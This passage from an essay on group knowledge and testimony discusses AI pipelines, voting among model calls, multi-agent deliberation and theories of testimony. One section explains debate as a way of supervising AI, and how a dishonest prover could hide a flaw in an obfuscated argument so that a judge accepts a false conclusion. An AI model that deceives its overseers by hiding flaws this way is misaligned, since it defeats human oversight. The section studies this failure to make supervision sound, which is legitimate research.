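In *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared nine models' direct answers with answers assembled from subanswers. They used 1,433 questions from six collections. Each question required several facts, which the models had to supply from memory. For the assembled answers, each call to a model contained one subquestion and not the original question. The researchers checked every set of subquestions by hand to ensure that correct subanswers would lead to the correct final answer.

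| Model | Question collection | Direct answers correct | Assembled answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Bamboogle | 31.7% | 61.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | FRAMES | 26.6% | 40.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | FRAMES | 71.7% | 64.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | MuSiQue | 53.9% | 46.1% |

The first row implies that on at least 29 per cent of the Bamboogle questions, Qwen's assembled answer was right and its direct answer was wrong. So a pipeline can often reach a correct conclusion that its components would reject. The last row implies that on at least 7.8 per cent of the MuSiQue questions, GPT-5.1's direct answer was right and its assembled answer was wrong.

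Whether the assembled answer is more accurate depends mainly on the strength of the model. Assembling the answer improved accuracy in 33 of 36 comparisons for the six weaker models but reduced it in 16 of 18 for the three strongest. Madhwal and colleagues suggest that strong models have already learned to take the intermediate steps themselves. Another possible reason is that a component that isn't given the original question lacks the information to determine how precise its answer needs to be, as with the date in the First Lady example.

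*Seeing and Solving Are Not Enough for Vision-Language Models* (2026) looks more closely at cases where the steps are right and the direct answer is wrong. It tests models that can process images on 1,077 questions about charts. It separately tests whether each model can extract the relevant information from the chart and whether it can solve the problem when given the correct information.

| Model | Questions with both steps right | Direct answer still wrong |
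|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 770 | 158 (20.5%) |
| Molmo | 774 | 296 (38.2%) |
| InternVL | 948 | 272 (28.7%) |

A pipeline that joined the two steps should have answered all of these questions correctly. A manager who discarded every assembled answer that differed from the model's direct answer would have lost hundreds of correct answers. But a manager usually can't confirm that both steps are right, as the researchers could with their answer key.

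When a model's direct answer conflicts with the one it assembles from subanswers, and there is no answer key, it is safer to doubt both. Madhwal and colleagues propose that the model should reply "I don't know" whenever the two conflict. This is like a group leaving a question open when its members reject what follows from their findings.

To support their proposal, they divide the number of correct direct answers that matched the assembled answer by the number of correct direct answers that did not. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, this ratio sometimes exceeded 50. The ratio can exaggerate how informative agreement is, because it also rises when agreement is common. If a model's two answers matched on 90 of 100 questions, and the direct answer was right equally often whether they matched or not, the ratio would be nine. Comparing how often the direct answer is right when the two answers match and when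 they don't is more useful. If a model's direct answer is right on 70 of 100 questions, its two answers match on 80, and the ratio is ten, then the direct answer is right about 80 per cent of the time when they match and 32 per cent when they don't.

Bottman and colleagues found a similar pattern in twelve models, using 403 to 625 questions from each of four collections and subquestions supplied by people. Models whose direct and assembled answers matched more often also gave more accurate direct answers, with correlations between 0.86 and 0.94. From eleven models, the researchers could predict the twelfth's accuracy from how often its answers matched, with an average error of three percentage points. They also asked for ten step-by-step solutions to the same question and measured how well the final answers agreed. This agreement tracked accuracy about as well on two collections, but on the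 other two the correlation fell to about 0.45. Repeating a question cannot replace splitting it up, because a model that is confidently wrong will give the same wrong answer all ten times.

### Voting on a million steps

The longest assembled answer so far is in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025). The task was the Towers of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests that the paper cites, leading models working alone usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero as the number of disks grew. So none of the components could have produced the whole solution.

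Their system, MAKER, uses a separate call to a model for every move. Each call contains the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the resulting position. The system keeps asking until one reply is ahead of every other by *k* votes. If each reply is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong replies are the same, the right reply wins with probability

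1 / [1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ].

Suppose *p* is 99.9 per cent. With one reply per move, the system would almost certainly make a mistake within the first few thousand moves. If it requires a lead of two votes, it has a 35 per cent chance of finishing without a mistake, and a lead of three raises that to 99.9 per cent. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three and a relatively small model, GPT-4.1 mini, and the system made every move correctly. They calculate that the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so assigning several judges to every premise remains practical even in a very long argument.

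Most questions don't have steps this easy to check. Because every call included the strategy, each position had one correct move, which the researchers knew. They could measure the model's error rate on a sample of moves before choosing how large a lead to require. The voting did not use the answer key, but it works only if the right reply is more common than any wrong one, which is hard to establish without a key. The employees in the pay case have no such strategy for determining whether the guard would work.

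Two replies also had to match exactly to count as votes for the same move. If the question were whether the guard is effective, someone would have to decide which differently worded replies meant the same thing.

Meyerson and colleagues distinguish *execution* (carrying out a plan) from *insight* (finding one), and say that this experiment tested only execution. They also built a system whose components propose ways to split a problem and then vote on the proposals. They report promising early results on multiplying large numbers, but those answers are easy to check too.

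### Copies of one model make the same mistakes

The formula for MAKER assumes that replies are independent, which is doubtful when they all come from one model. Meyerson and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 mini twice on the same 10,000 moves and found none that it got wrong both times. But if the model makes about one mistake per thousand moves, each run contains only about ten, so this test could detect only a strong tendency to repeat mistakes.

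The full run was a better test of whether mistakes were independent. If they were, the first two replies should both have been wrong on at most one or two of the million moves. Both were wrong much more often than that when the researchers counted every reply, including very long ones and those with formatting errors. Discarding such replies removed some of the repeated mistakes, apparently because a model that has gone wrong tends to ramble. Even so, one move took 18 rounds of voting, and a few had unusually high error rates for no obvious reason.

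MAKER could tolerate this because the right move still got the most votes. On a harder question, a wrong answer may be the most common, and then collecting more votes makes that answer more likely to win, as with jurors who all hear the same convincing liar.

Figures in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) allow a rough comparison with the jury theorem. A small model got 74.2 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems right when it worked through each problem once, and 80.8 per cent when it solved each problem several times and its most common answer was used. Three independent voters who were each right 74.2 per cent of the time would reach the right majority verdict 83.5 per cent of the time, and a larger group would do better still. Wrong answers to the problems can also differ from one another, which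 should make it easier for the right answer to be the most common. The model's attempts therefore probably shared many mistakes.

Meyerson and colleagues suggest that rewording the question for each voter might make the mistakes less alike. Using different models might also help, but Yang and colleagues point out that models often share training data, so different models may not be independent either.

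### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Voting on each step also fails if nobody can tell which step is wrong. An *obfuscated argument* has a false conclusion, but its flaw is hidden so well that every step looks sound. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with prime numbers. Let *x* be the product of two enormous primes. A standard test quickly establishes that *x* is not prime without revealing the factors of *x*, and no known method can find them in a reasonable time.

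Suppose, in a simplified version of their example, that somebody claims *x* is prime when it is really the product of two primes. They divide the numbers between 1 and the square root of *x* into 1,000 equal ranges, and claim of each range that it contains no factor of *x*. Exactly one of these claims is false, because the smaller prime lies in one of the ranges. But nobody can tell which, so each claim seems about 99.9 per cent likely to be true. Adding more judges doesn't help, since they can't find the factor either. If a group votes on the claims one at a time, it will accept all 1,000 and conclude that *x* is prime.

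Any component that can run the standard test would rightly reject this conclusion if asked about it directly. Its rejection would be based on evidence about *x* as a whole, like the vibration in the space shuttle example.

Obfuscated arguments are a serious problem for *debate*, a proposed method of supervising AI in which two systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. In the original version, one debater splits a claim into subclaims and the other picks one to challenge, and they repeat this until they reach a subclaim simple enough for the judge to check. An honest challenger loses if it can't find the flaw in an argument, even if both debaters have established that there is one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that such arguments arose naturally in experiments that Barnes reported in 2020.

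In their own version, *prover-estimator debate*, the second debater no longer has to find the flaw. A prover splits the claim into subclaims, and an estimator gives a probability for each and for all of them being true together. The prover then picks a subclaim and argues that its probability is too high or too low. If the prover is right about the direction, its reward depends on the size of the error. The debate continues with that subclaim, and in the last round a human judgment replaces the estimator's probability.

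Suppose the prover splits the possible factors of *x* into ten ranges at a time. The estimator can give each claim a probability of 90 per cent, and give zero probability to all ten being true. Whichever range the prover picks probably contains no factor, so the estimate is only ten points too low. In the next round the estimator gives each of the ten smaller ranges 99 per cent, and is probably off by only one point. The prover therefore gains very little from hiding the flaw. The estimator can also say that each step is probably right and the conclusion is wrong, which a group voting yes or no on each premise cannot.

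Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two main results about this kind of debate.

- *Soundness*: whatever strategy a dishonest prover uses, some estimator with not much more computing power can prevent it from profiting, on average, from false claims by more than a small margin.
- *Completeness*: an honest prover can win against any estimator if it can answer all the subquestions and its argument is *stable*.

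An argument is stable if small doubts about its steps do not add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. More precisely, it is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each subanswer has a probability of at most *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most *ρε* of changing. For example, an argument might conclude that most studies support a certain drug. If two thirds of them do, *ρ* is 4, however many studies there are.

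When a conclusion depends on every premise, as in the pay case, *ρ* equals the number of premises if they are all true, because the premises might fail on different occasions and any one failure would overturn the conclusion. The new method takes much less work than checking a full argument only when *ρ* is far smaller than the number of subclaims at each stage, so it helps least with conclusions like the employees'. If every available argument for a true claim is too unstable, the prover loses even though it is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this for the sake of safety, since the method can't distinguish true conclusions from false ones when the arguments are unstable.

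The results also assume that the human judge answers the simplest questions correctly. The computing power the estimator needs grows exponentially with the number of subclaims at each stage, so the prover can introduce only a few at a time. The 2026 revision changes the definition of stability to correct a mistake in the main theorem of an earlier version.

### Letting the components talk

The components could instead discuss the whole question together, as Pettit's groups do when they review a straw vote. *The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models do this, using 710 moral disputes from Reddit and 1,044 news stories. GPT-5 broke each one into short facts and marked those that could affect the verdict. Each participant, a copy of a language model, received some of the facts and an initial position for or against. The participants then exchanged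 views for three rounds.

The participants' opening statements together included almost all of the important facts. After three rounds, between 22 and 72 per cent of those facts had disappeared, depending on the model, the type of case, and which participants could communicate. Repeated revision causes some loss by itself, but discussion made it much worse. In the news cases, copies of GPT-4.1 lost about 19 per cent of the important facts when they revised their statements without seeing anyone else's, and 68 per cent when they discussed them. In each round, a participant received only its own previous statement and those of others, so the group could not recover a fact once everyone had left it out.

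The researchers then examined moral disputes on which human readers overwhelmingly agreed, and which a single model judged correctly when it had all the facts. In 19.2 per cent of these cases, most of the participants gave the wrong verdict after a discussion. The sample contained at most 100 disputes, so the true rate could easily be as low as one in eight or higher than one in four. Because the single model had judged every case correctly, discussion could not improve on its verdicts. The result therefore shows that discussion can lead models to a wrong verdict where a single model was right, but not that it makes models less accurate overall.

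Lackey's full-disclosure test assumes rational deliberation, whereas these participants disclosed nearly everything at the start and then lost much of it. Wan and colleagues suggest that groups keep a shared record of the evidence. A premise-based procedure already does part of this by recording its findings, but it leaves out any fact that doesn't appear in them.

In the news cases, a mixed group of GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept 60 per cent of the important facts, compared with 36 per cent for a group of three GPT models. The mixed group may have done better mainly because it included models that drop fewer facts. In fully connected discussions, groups of only Gemini models kept 65 per cent and groups of only Qwen models kept 72 per cent.

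AgentAuditor, a system by Yang and colleagues, breaks each participant's reasoning into steps and merges matching steps into a tree that branches wherever the participants disagree. At each split, another model compares the next few steps of each branch and chooses the better-supported branch. In one example, the model rejects a line of reasoning for counting a person who is not in the problem.

Across four ways of organizing the participants and four sets of problems, auditing was right about 3.2 percentage points more often than a majority vote on the final answers. The benefit came from cases where the majority was wrong and at least one participant was right. On the school mathematics problems, auditing found the right answer in 65 per cent of these cases, but it also rejected 2.7 per cent of the majority's correct answers. At those rates, auditing improves accuracy if the majority is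 wrong in more than about 4 per cent of the cases where somebody has the right answer. Most of the models were small, and the benefit was smaller for better models. With the strongest model tested, auditing added less than one percentage point on these problems.

An audit can overrule nearly everyone, but it only chooses among answers that participants have given, so unlike a decomposition pipeline, it cannot reach a conclusion that no participant would assert. It also helps little when all the participants make the same mistake, because their reasoning then never diverges.

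## What grounds trust in the word of such a group or system

The city that receives the air-pollution report took no part in writing it, and someone who asks a decomposition pipeline a question usually sees only the answer. Both depend on *testimony*, the philosophical term for what we learn from what others tell us. Discussions of testimony usually start with a speaker who believes what they say. An assembled conclusion may have no such speaker, so its audience needs a reason to accept it that doesn't depend on anyone believing it.

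### Three theories of testimony

*Reductionists*, whose tradition goes back to David Hume, hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think a speaker is reliable, and that those reasons must not ultimately come from further testimony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives the example of a friend who tells you your team won last night. If you know she is a reliable sports reporter, you can infer from her record that the team probably won.

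Reductionism doesn't require a speaker to believe what she says, but the hearer's inference normally depends on it. A friend says the team won because she thinks so, and she thinks so because she saw the result. If nobody behind a statement believes it, the hearer needs evidence about how often statements produced in that way are true. *Global* reductionists think it is enough to know that people generally tell the truth, but this is little help here because people generally do so by saying what they believe. *Local* reductionists require reasons to trust this speaker on this occasion, and a committee's record on similar questions could provide them. Critics say this asks too much, because a traveller can learn the way to her hotel from a stranger she knows almost nothing about. But the traveller knows how people come to know their own streets, and she has no comparable knowledge of an unfamiliar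 voting procedure.

*Non-reductionists* believe that hearers have a default right to accept what people tell them unless they have a defeater. Thomas Reid defended this view in the eighteenth century by arguing that people are naturally disposed to tell the truth, to believe one another, and to sense when a speaker can't be trusted. When a group assembles its conclusion from votes on the premises, honesty ensures only that members vote on each premise according to their beliefs. The default right might therefore cover the premises, but extending it to the conclusion requires a further argument.

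Many philosophers think a default right to believe what one is told is too generous. Lackey imagines someone who sees aliens drop a notebook. It is written in what looks like English and reports that hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no reason to doubt the report, but it would be irrational simply to believe it. Someone who encounters an AI pipeline without knowing how it works or how often it is right is in much the same position.

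On the *assurance view*, as Nickel describes it in a handbook chapter, I can gain knowledge from people because, in telling me something, they assure me that it is true. Telling is something like promising, and it makes the speaker responsible for my coming to believe the truth. This theory has the most trouble with assembled conclusions. Faulkner (2018), in *Collective Testimony and Collective Knowledge*, explains that on the philosopher Richard Moran's version, speakers can properly give this assurance only if they know or justifiably believe what they say. If no member believes the conclusion, the group has to give the assurance, and it can do so properly only if the group itself justifiably believes the conclusion.

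A standard objection is that assurances seem to add nothing to the hearer's justification. Suppose a friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open, and Evelyn, who knows your friend as well as you do, overhears. Your friend assured only you, yet Evelyn's belief seems just as well justified as yours. Only you have the right to complain if the shop turns out to be shut. Speakers who expect complaints have a reason to be careful, but their care makes the statement more reliable for eavesdroppers too.

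### The teacher who does not believe what she teaches

In Lackey's example, a creationist teacher named Stella tells her class that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. If the children come to know this although Stella does not, the *transmission view* is false. On that view, a hearer can gain knowledge from a speaker's word only if the speaker already has it, just as people can remember only what they knew earlier. Lackey gives a reliabilist explanation, on which the children can learn from Stella because she follows the textbooks, which makes what she says about evolution reliable.

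Stella passes on a view that biologists hold for good reasons. Faulkner points out that the scientists' knowledge still reaches the children, even though Stella lacks it herself. The case is therefore compatible with a weaker principle, that *somebody* earlier in the chain must know. A conclusion that nobody believes does not meet even this requirement, so Stella's case alone does not show that an outsider can learn such a conclusion from a group.

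In a case from the philosopher Peter Graham, another creationist teacher finds a fossil on a school trip, correctly works out a new claim in evolutionary theory from it, and tells his pupils. He does not believe the claim, and nobody else has ever thought of it, but it seems that the pupils can come to know it. Faulkner thinks this is because the teacher has correctly combined his knowledge of what the fossil looks like with his knowledge of what evolutionary theory implies about such fossils. If nobody knew that the theory was true, or if the teacher had not seen the fossil properly, we would not be tempted to say that the pupils had learned anything. Faulkner therefore revises the principle again to require that either someone earlier in the chain or "the chain taken collectively" knows the claim.

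Faulkner finds the same structure in Edwin Hutchins's account of how eight men navigated the USS *Palau* into port before satellite positioning. Every three minutes, some of them took bearings on three landmarks and another measured the depth of the water. A plotter drew the bearings on a chart, fixed the ship's position, and checked the charted depth there against the measured one. Faulkner imagines that the plotter strangely believes all depth measurements are wrong. As long as the plotter follows the procedure, the head of navigation can still learn from him where the ship is.

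The inspector, the engineer and the accountant fit this pattern well. Each knows one premise, and the manager can learn the conclusion if somebody or something combines their findings correctly. The three employees fit it less well, because employee A's doubts about the guard may come from real evidence, whereas the plotter's conviction is not evidence about the depth of the water. Together, the employees may have grounds both for and against each premise, and an outsider would need to know which are stronger.

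What the hearer knows about the speaker also matters. Bradley could learn from Millicent only because she didn't mention her reason to distrust her eyes. Stella's pupils might likewise lose confidence if they discovered that she rejects evolution, and regain it if they learned that she was following a textbook by biologists. A reader who finds out that no member of a committee believes its report needs a similar explanation of where the report came from.

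Faulkner's other main example comes from John Hardwig, who in 1985 described a physics experiment that took 99 people and 280 person-years of work. No single physicist could set out all the grounds for the result. Hardwig concluded that either people can know things without having the evidence for them, or the community of physicists knows the result although no individual does. He preferred the second option. Faulkner agrees that the knowledge is collective but denies that there has to be a collective knower, since the knowledge can be spread along the chain without belonging to any single mind. A reader of the physicists' paper does not have to settle this dispute, because on either view good evidence must exist somewhere among the contributors, and they must have combined it properly.

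### When the group itself speaks

The philosopher Deborah Tollefsen uses the example of the United Nations Population Commission, which has 47 members and in 2002 published a report on twelve indicators such as total population and infant mortality. *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives a hypothetical version in which the report claims that the population rose in North America, stayed the same in Central America and fell in South America. Different members study different regions and don't share their findings, so none of them believes the whole claim until they read it in the report. It still seems natural to say that the Commission told its readers about all three regions.

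Tollefsen (2007), in *Group testimony*, gives a reductionist account of why readers may believe such a report. She argues that there are ways to monitor the trustworthiness and competence of the group itself, and that readers have background beliefs that help them judge how reliable its reports are. She rejects both a default right to believe groups and the idea that readers must check how trustworthy the individual members are. Her account suits assembled conclusions because a group can be unreliable even when its members are reliable. The FBI's field agents were right about the flying lessons, but the Bureau failed to put their reports together.

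Tollefsen's account is harder to apply to a group with no fixed membership or procedure. In *Wikipedia and the Epistemology of Testimony* (2009), she asks whether Wikipedia is a source of testimony and, if so, what kind. According to a review of the volume *Collective Epistemology*, she has also argued that some groups can testify and others cannot. The three specialists whom the manager hired separately may not be able to testify as a group. Each can report a finding, but the manager's firm combines the findings and announces the result.

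Miranda Fricker, in *Group Testimony?* (2012), defends an assurance view for groups. She begins with Edward Craig's distinction between a *good informant* and a mere *source of information*. If my friend comes home from a match with a sunburned nose, I can learn that the afternoon was sunny, but he has not told me so. Kant's neighbours could tell the time from his regular walks. If he had overslept, he would have inconvenienced them without betraying their trust, because he had never undertaken to tell them the time. If a neighbour had asked him the time and he had carelessly given the wrong answer, she would have had reason to resent it. Fricker thinks trusting people means relying on them to do something competently and for the right sort of reason.

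On her account, a group can be a good informant if its members are jointly committed to being trustworthy about whether *p*. She imagines a committee that lets food companies influence its report on the health risks of food additives. A citizen who believed the report and later learned of this would rightly feel betrayed, not just misinformed as by a faulty barometer. The commitment concerns whether *p* is true, so members can make it before they know the answer and keep it by investigating each premise carefully, even if they disagree with the group's conclusion. The employees could make such a commitment to the people who will work beside the guard.

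Faulkner objects that this explains too few cases, because people do not ordinarily have this kind of relation to the groups whose statements they learn from. In Fricker's account, a hearer trusts a particular party, who takes responsibility for what that hearer comes to believe. Fricker could reply that a public report addresses the whole public, which seems right for a committee on food safety. This reply seems less suited to someone who comes across the physicists' result in a newspaper, and that person can surely learn from it too.

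Lackey separates two questions that Fricker answers together, one of which is what it takes for a group to assert something. Ball reports in *Critical Notice* that, on Lackey's account, a group can do this through the coordinated acts of its members or through a spokesperson with the authority to speak for it, who need not be a member. A company can hire a lawyer to state its legal position, and it then asserts that position even if no member does. Lackey treats assertion differently from belief because, as Dunn notes, she thinks we can authorize other people to speak for us but not to believe for us. So when the chairperson announces the vote in the pay case, the employees' group can assert a conclusion that, on Lackey's account, it does not believe.

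The other question is when a hearer is justified in believing what the group asserts. Lackey again appeals to the reliability of the statement. Her general theory of testimony also requires the hearer to have some positive reasons for trusting it, though these can be weaker than reductionists demand. Neither requirement depends on what the members believe. So although Lackey denies that a group can justifiedly believe what no member believes, her views seem to allow an outsider to gain a justified belief from such a group, as Stella's pupils do from Stella. A city deciding whether to act on the air-pollution report can then ask how reliable the report is without settling the dispute about group belief.

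Whether a group's statement is reliable depends partly on its spokesperson. However good the group's procedure for reaching conclusions, the public can't rely on the announcement if the spokesperson is guessing. Hyska (2023), in *On Group Lies and Lying to Oneself*, describes a spokesperson for a drug company who is asked at a press conference whether its slow-release opioid is safe if somebody crushes the coating. She has the authority to answer but doesn't know what the company thinks, so she guesses that it is safe. Most of the board know from confidential tests that it is not.

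### Who answers for a false conclusion

Lackey distinguishes a *rogue* spokesperson from a *bad* one. A group can disavow a rogue's statement because the group never made it, but has to retract a bad spokesperson's statement because that spokesperson had real authority to speak for it. A chairperson who invented the votes on the guard would presumably be a rogue. If the votes were genuine and the conclusion is false, the group has to retract the conclusion, even though every employee privately rejected it.

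Retracting a statement does not settle who was at fault. Hyska recounts two of Lackey's examples of how companies exploit this. Volkswagen blamed "a couple of software engineers" for the deception that let it evade emissions standards between 2008 and 2015. The chip maker National Semiconductor instead took full responsibility for defrauding the US government over untested chips and denied that any individual employee deserved blame.

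When an assembled conclusion leads to a mistake, identifying which part of the work went wrong helps to assign responsibility. The engineer should answer for a careless test of the guard. If all three premises were true but the sacrifice was still a mistake because the company was about to close the workshop anyway, whoever chose the premises is at fault. If the specialists all worked carefully and one was unlucky, nobody may deserve blame, but the company still owes something to anyone it harmed by acting on the conclusion. Employee A was right about the guard but agreed to a procedure that could overrule A, and so shares responsibility for using it.

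Dividing up a question can also be a way of avoiding responsibility. In a variation on Hyska's case, an executive deliberately keeps the spokesperson uninformed and the board unaware of what she will say, so that nobody can accuse the company of intending to deceive the public. A company could do much the same by asking one team how users take the drug and another what happens when the coating breaks, and asking nobody to compare the answers. Each team could then truthfully deny knowing that the drug was dangerous. Whoever arranged the division should answer for this, even if they never learned what the teams found.

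### Assertions or instrument readings

A language model that outputs a false sentence may have made a false assertion, or it may be more like a thermometer that shows the wrong temperature. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that something can make assertions only if its outputs have a descriptive function and the agents it deals with can sanction it. They include the second requirement because they regard assertion as a social practice governed by norms. A model that has only learned to continue text fails the first requirement. Further training for correctness may give a model's outputs a descriptive function, but the model still fails the second requirement because nobody can really sanction it. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025), in *Chatbot Apologies*, discuss models that apologize for their mistakes. A chatbot can apologize after every error without losing anything,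 whereas a person's apology usually involves some sacrifice or risk of blame.

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, proposes that a chatbot's outputs are literally meaningless but have meaning within a game of make-believe in which users treat the chatbot as if it were talking. Users can still learn about the world through this "quasi-testimony", and Mallory connects this with how scientists learn from instruments. Another proposal is that chatbots make *proto-assertions*, which lie between asserting and not asserting, by analogy with the stages through which the ability to assert develops.

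Many philosophers hold that someone else can be responsible for what a chatbot says. Butlin and Viebahn allow that people can use AI systems to make assertions by proxy, much as a company uses a lawyer, and others assign responsibility for a chatbot's outputs to its owners. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* objects that we must attribute commitments to chatbots themselves to make sense of our conversations with them. That may be true of how people experience these conversations, but someone who loses money because of a false answer needs a party that can pay, and attributing a commitment to a program does not provide one.

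These arguments mostly concern a single chatbot talking to a user. An asserter is even harder to find in a pipeline. When the pipeline for the First Lady question ends with "Bess Truman", the last component has at most asserted that Harry Truman was married to her, and no component has asserted that she was First Lady when the war ended. If a vague subanswer leads the pipeline to "Eleanor Roosevelt" instead, the components may have nothing to retract, even if we could sanction them.

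A pipeline's final output does not automatically have the function of describing the world either, even if its components' outputs do. A developer may have trained each component to answer its own question correctly without ever testing whether the combined answers are correct. In that case, it is doubtful that the final output has this function.

Treating the pipeline as an instrument avoids these problems. A digital thermometer has a sensor, a converter and a display, none of which has a belief about the temperature. We can test the whole device against known temperatures without knowing which part produced the reading. The comparison is limited because a thermometer answers one kind of question over a known range, whereas people can ask a pipeline almost anything. An operator who presents the pipeline's answers as its own can still assert them, and the hearer then has the operator's word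 as well as the instrument's reading.

### Relying on the record

One reason to accept an assembled answer is that the system's earlier assembled answers were mostly right. Reductionists give this reason, and it applies equally to committees, pipelines and thermometers. But the hearer has to know about the record. Suppose one pipeline is reliable and another is not, and you don't know which is which. It would be odd to say that you are justified in believing the first pipeline's answer but not the second's. David Barnett makes this objection to some reliabilist theories of testimony, using an example of two people giving information about traffic.

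The record must cover answers from the whole system, because components that are usually right can still combine into a system that is often wrong. It should also include enough answers to rule out a high error rate. A system that gives 100 answers without a mistake could still have an error rate of 3 per cent, since a system that bad would answer 100 questions correctly about one time in 20. Ruling out an error rate of 1 per cent to the same standard takes about 300 answers without a mistake, or 150 years of reports from a committee that reports twice a year.

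Establishing a track record also requires someone to find out the right answers independently, which is easy for the weather and hard for the long-term effects of a new drug. A record loses much of its value when the operator replaces a component, when users start asking different kinds of question, or when the answer is one of the unusual ones that the components would reject if asked directly. An operator who publishes the record may also have chosen which tests to include. A good record is therefore stronger evidence for routine answers than for answers to the unprecedented questions that people most want a group of experts or a powerful AI system to settle.

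### Relying on the operator's commitment

An operator can instead offer compensation for false answers. For example, a company might charge £20 per answer and pay £1,000 to any customer who shows that an answer was false. It would lose money if more than 2 per cent of its answers led to successful claims. A customer who thinks the company understands its business can infer that its error rate is probably below 2 per cent, without seeing any test results.

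The inference fails if customers don't discover the errors. If they notice only one false answer in ten, the company can be wrong 20 per cent of the time and still break even. The inference also fails if the company is careless about its own finances or expects to close before the claims arrive. Compensation is a poor substitute for the truth when the mistake is serious, because the employees would rather have a guard that works than a refund after an accident.

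Unlike a track record, a commitment can cover a question that nobody has asked before, and it gives the hearer somebody to hold responsible. Fricker would add that only a commitment makes trust appropriate, as opposed to mere reliance. But a commitment gives a reason to *believe* the answer only if it makes the operator more careful or shows that the operator has good evidence. A sincere promise from a company that has never tested its pipeline would give customers someone to blame but almost no reason to think the answer true. Many operators also disclaim responsibility for what their systems produce, so their users have to treat the system as an instrument and ask for its track record.

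### Drawing the conclusion from disclosed premises

The group or operator can also disclose the premises and let the hearer draw the conclusion. If the First Lady pipeline shows its three subanswers, the user can see that the answer follows from them. The manager can likewise infer from the three specialists' reports that the company needs the guard, and may be the first person to believe it. It then doesn't matter that no specialist believed the conclusion, because the manager takes the engineer's word only about the guard and the accountant's only about the accounts. Each report is ordinary testimony from a speaker who believes it.

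Disclosure can reveal problems that are not apparent from the conclusion alone. If Silva's three detectives reported only that somebody stole the painting, a hearer would not learn that each has evidence against a different suspect, and so would miss a reason to check that evidence.

In *Upholding Epistemic Agency*, Jülich (2026) proposes compulsory disclosure for AI systems in matters such as health, liberty, legal status and public debate. A system could assert or deny a claim only if it can produce a certificate that the public can inspect and challenge, such as cited records together with a computation that others can audit. Otherwise it would have to return "Undetermined". He argues that this third answer is unavoidable, because a system that always answered yes or no with a sound certificate would in effect have a method for settling every question in its scope, and systems rarely have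 one. A certificate for an assembled conclusion would presumably have to support every premise and the step that combines them, so one unsupported premise would make the conclusion undetermined.

Jülich allows a certificate to include measured probabilities, but he doesn't think they justify asserting something outright. That is a reasonable rule for a chatbot that discusses elections, where he worries that confident verdicts discourage citizens from thinking for themselves. In medicine, it could harm patients. If a diagnostic system is right 99 per cent of the time and nobody can explain how, patients may be better off hearing its answer along with that figure than hearing "Undetermined".

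Assessing what a group discloses takes time and some expertise. The city council can follow the inference from particle levels to disease, but it cannot judge the measurements, so it still needs a reason to trust whoever made them. Some premises are confidential, such as a company's accounts or a patient's history. Hearers can also accept a long argument because every step looks sound, which is the same mistake a group makes when it reasons from premises that are each probable. They can assess only what the group discloses, which may leave out evidence that made a member doubt the conclusion. Readers have a much better chance of noticing such an omission if the group publishes its dissents along with its findings.

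Nobody can follow every step of a very long argument. Hearers could check a sample of the steps to see whether the work was generally careless. But if the conclusion depends on a thousand steps and one of them is wrong, someone who checks a hundred at random has only a one in ten chance of finding it. For a million-move solution to the Towers of Hanoi, a short program could check every move and confirm that the disks ended up on the right peg. The program's track record would then give people who relied on it an excellent reason to accept the solution without having followed it.
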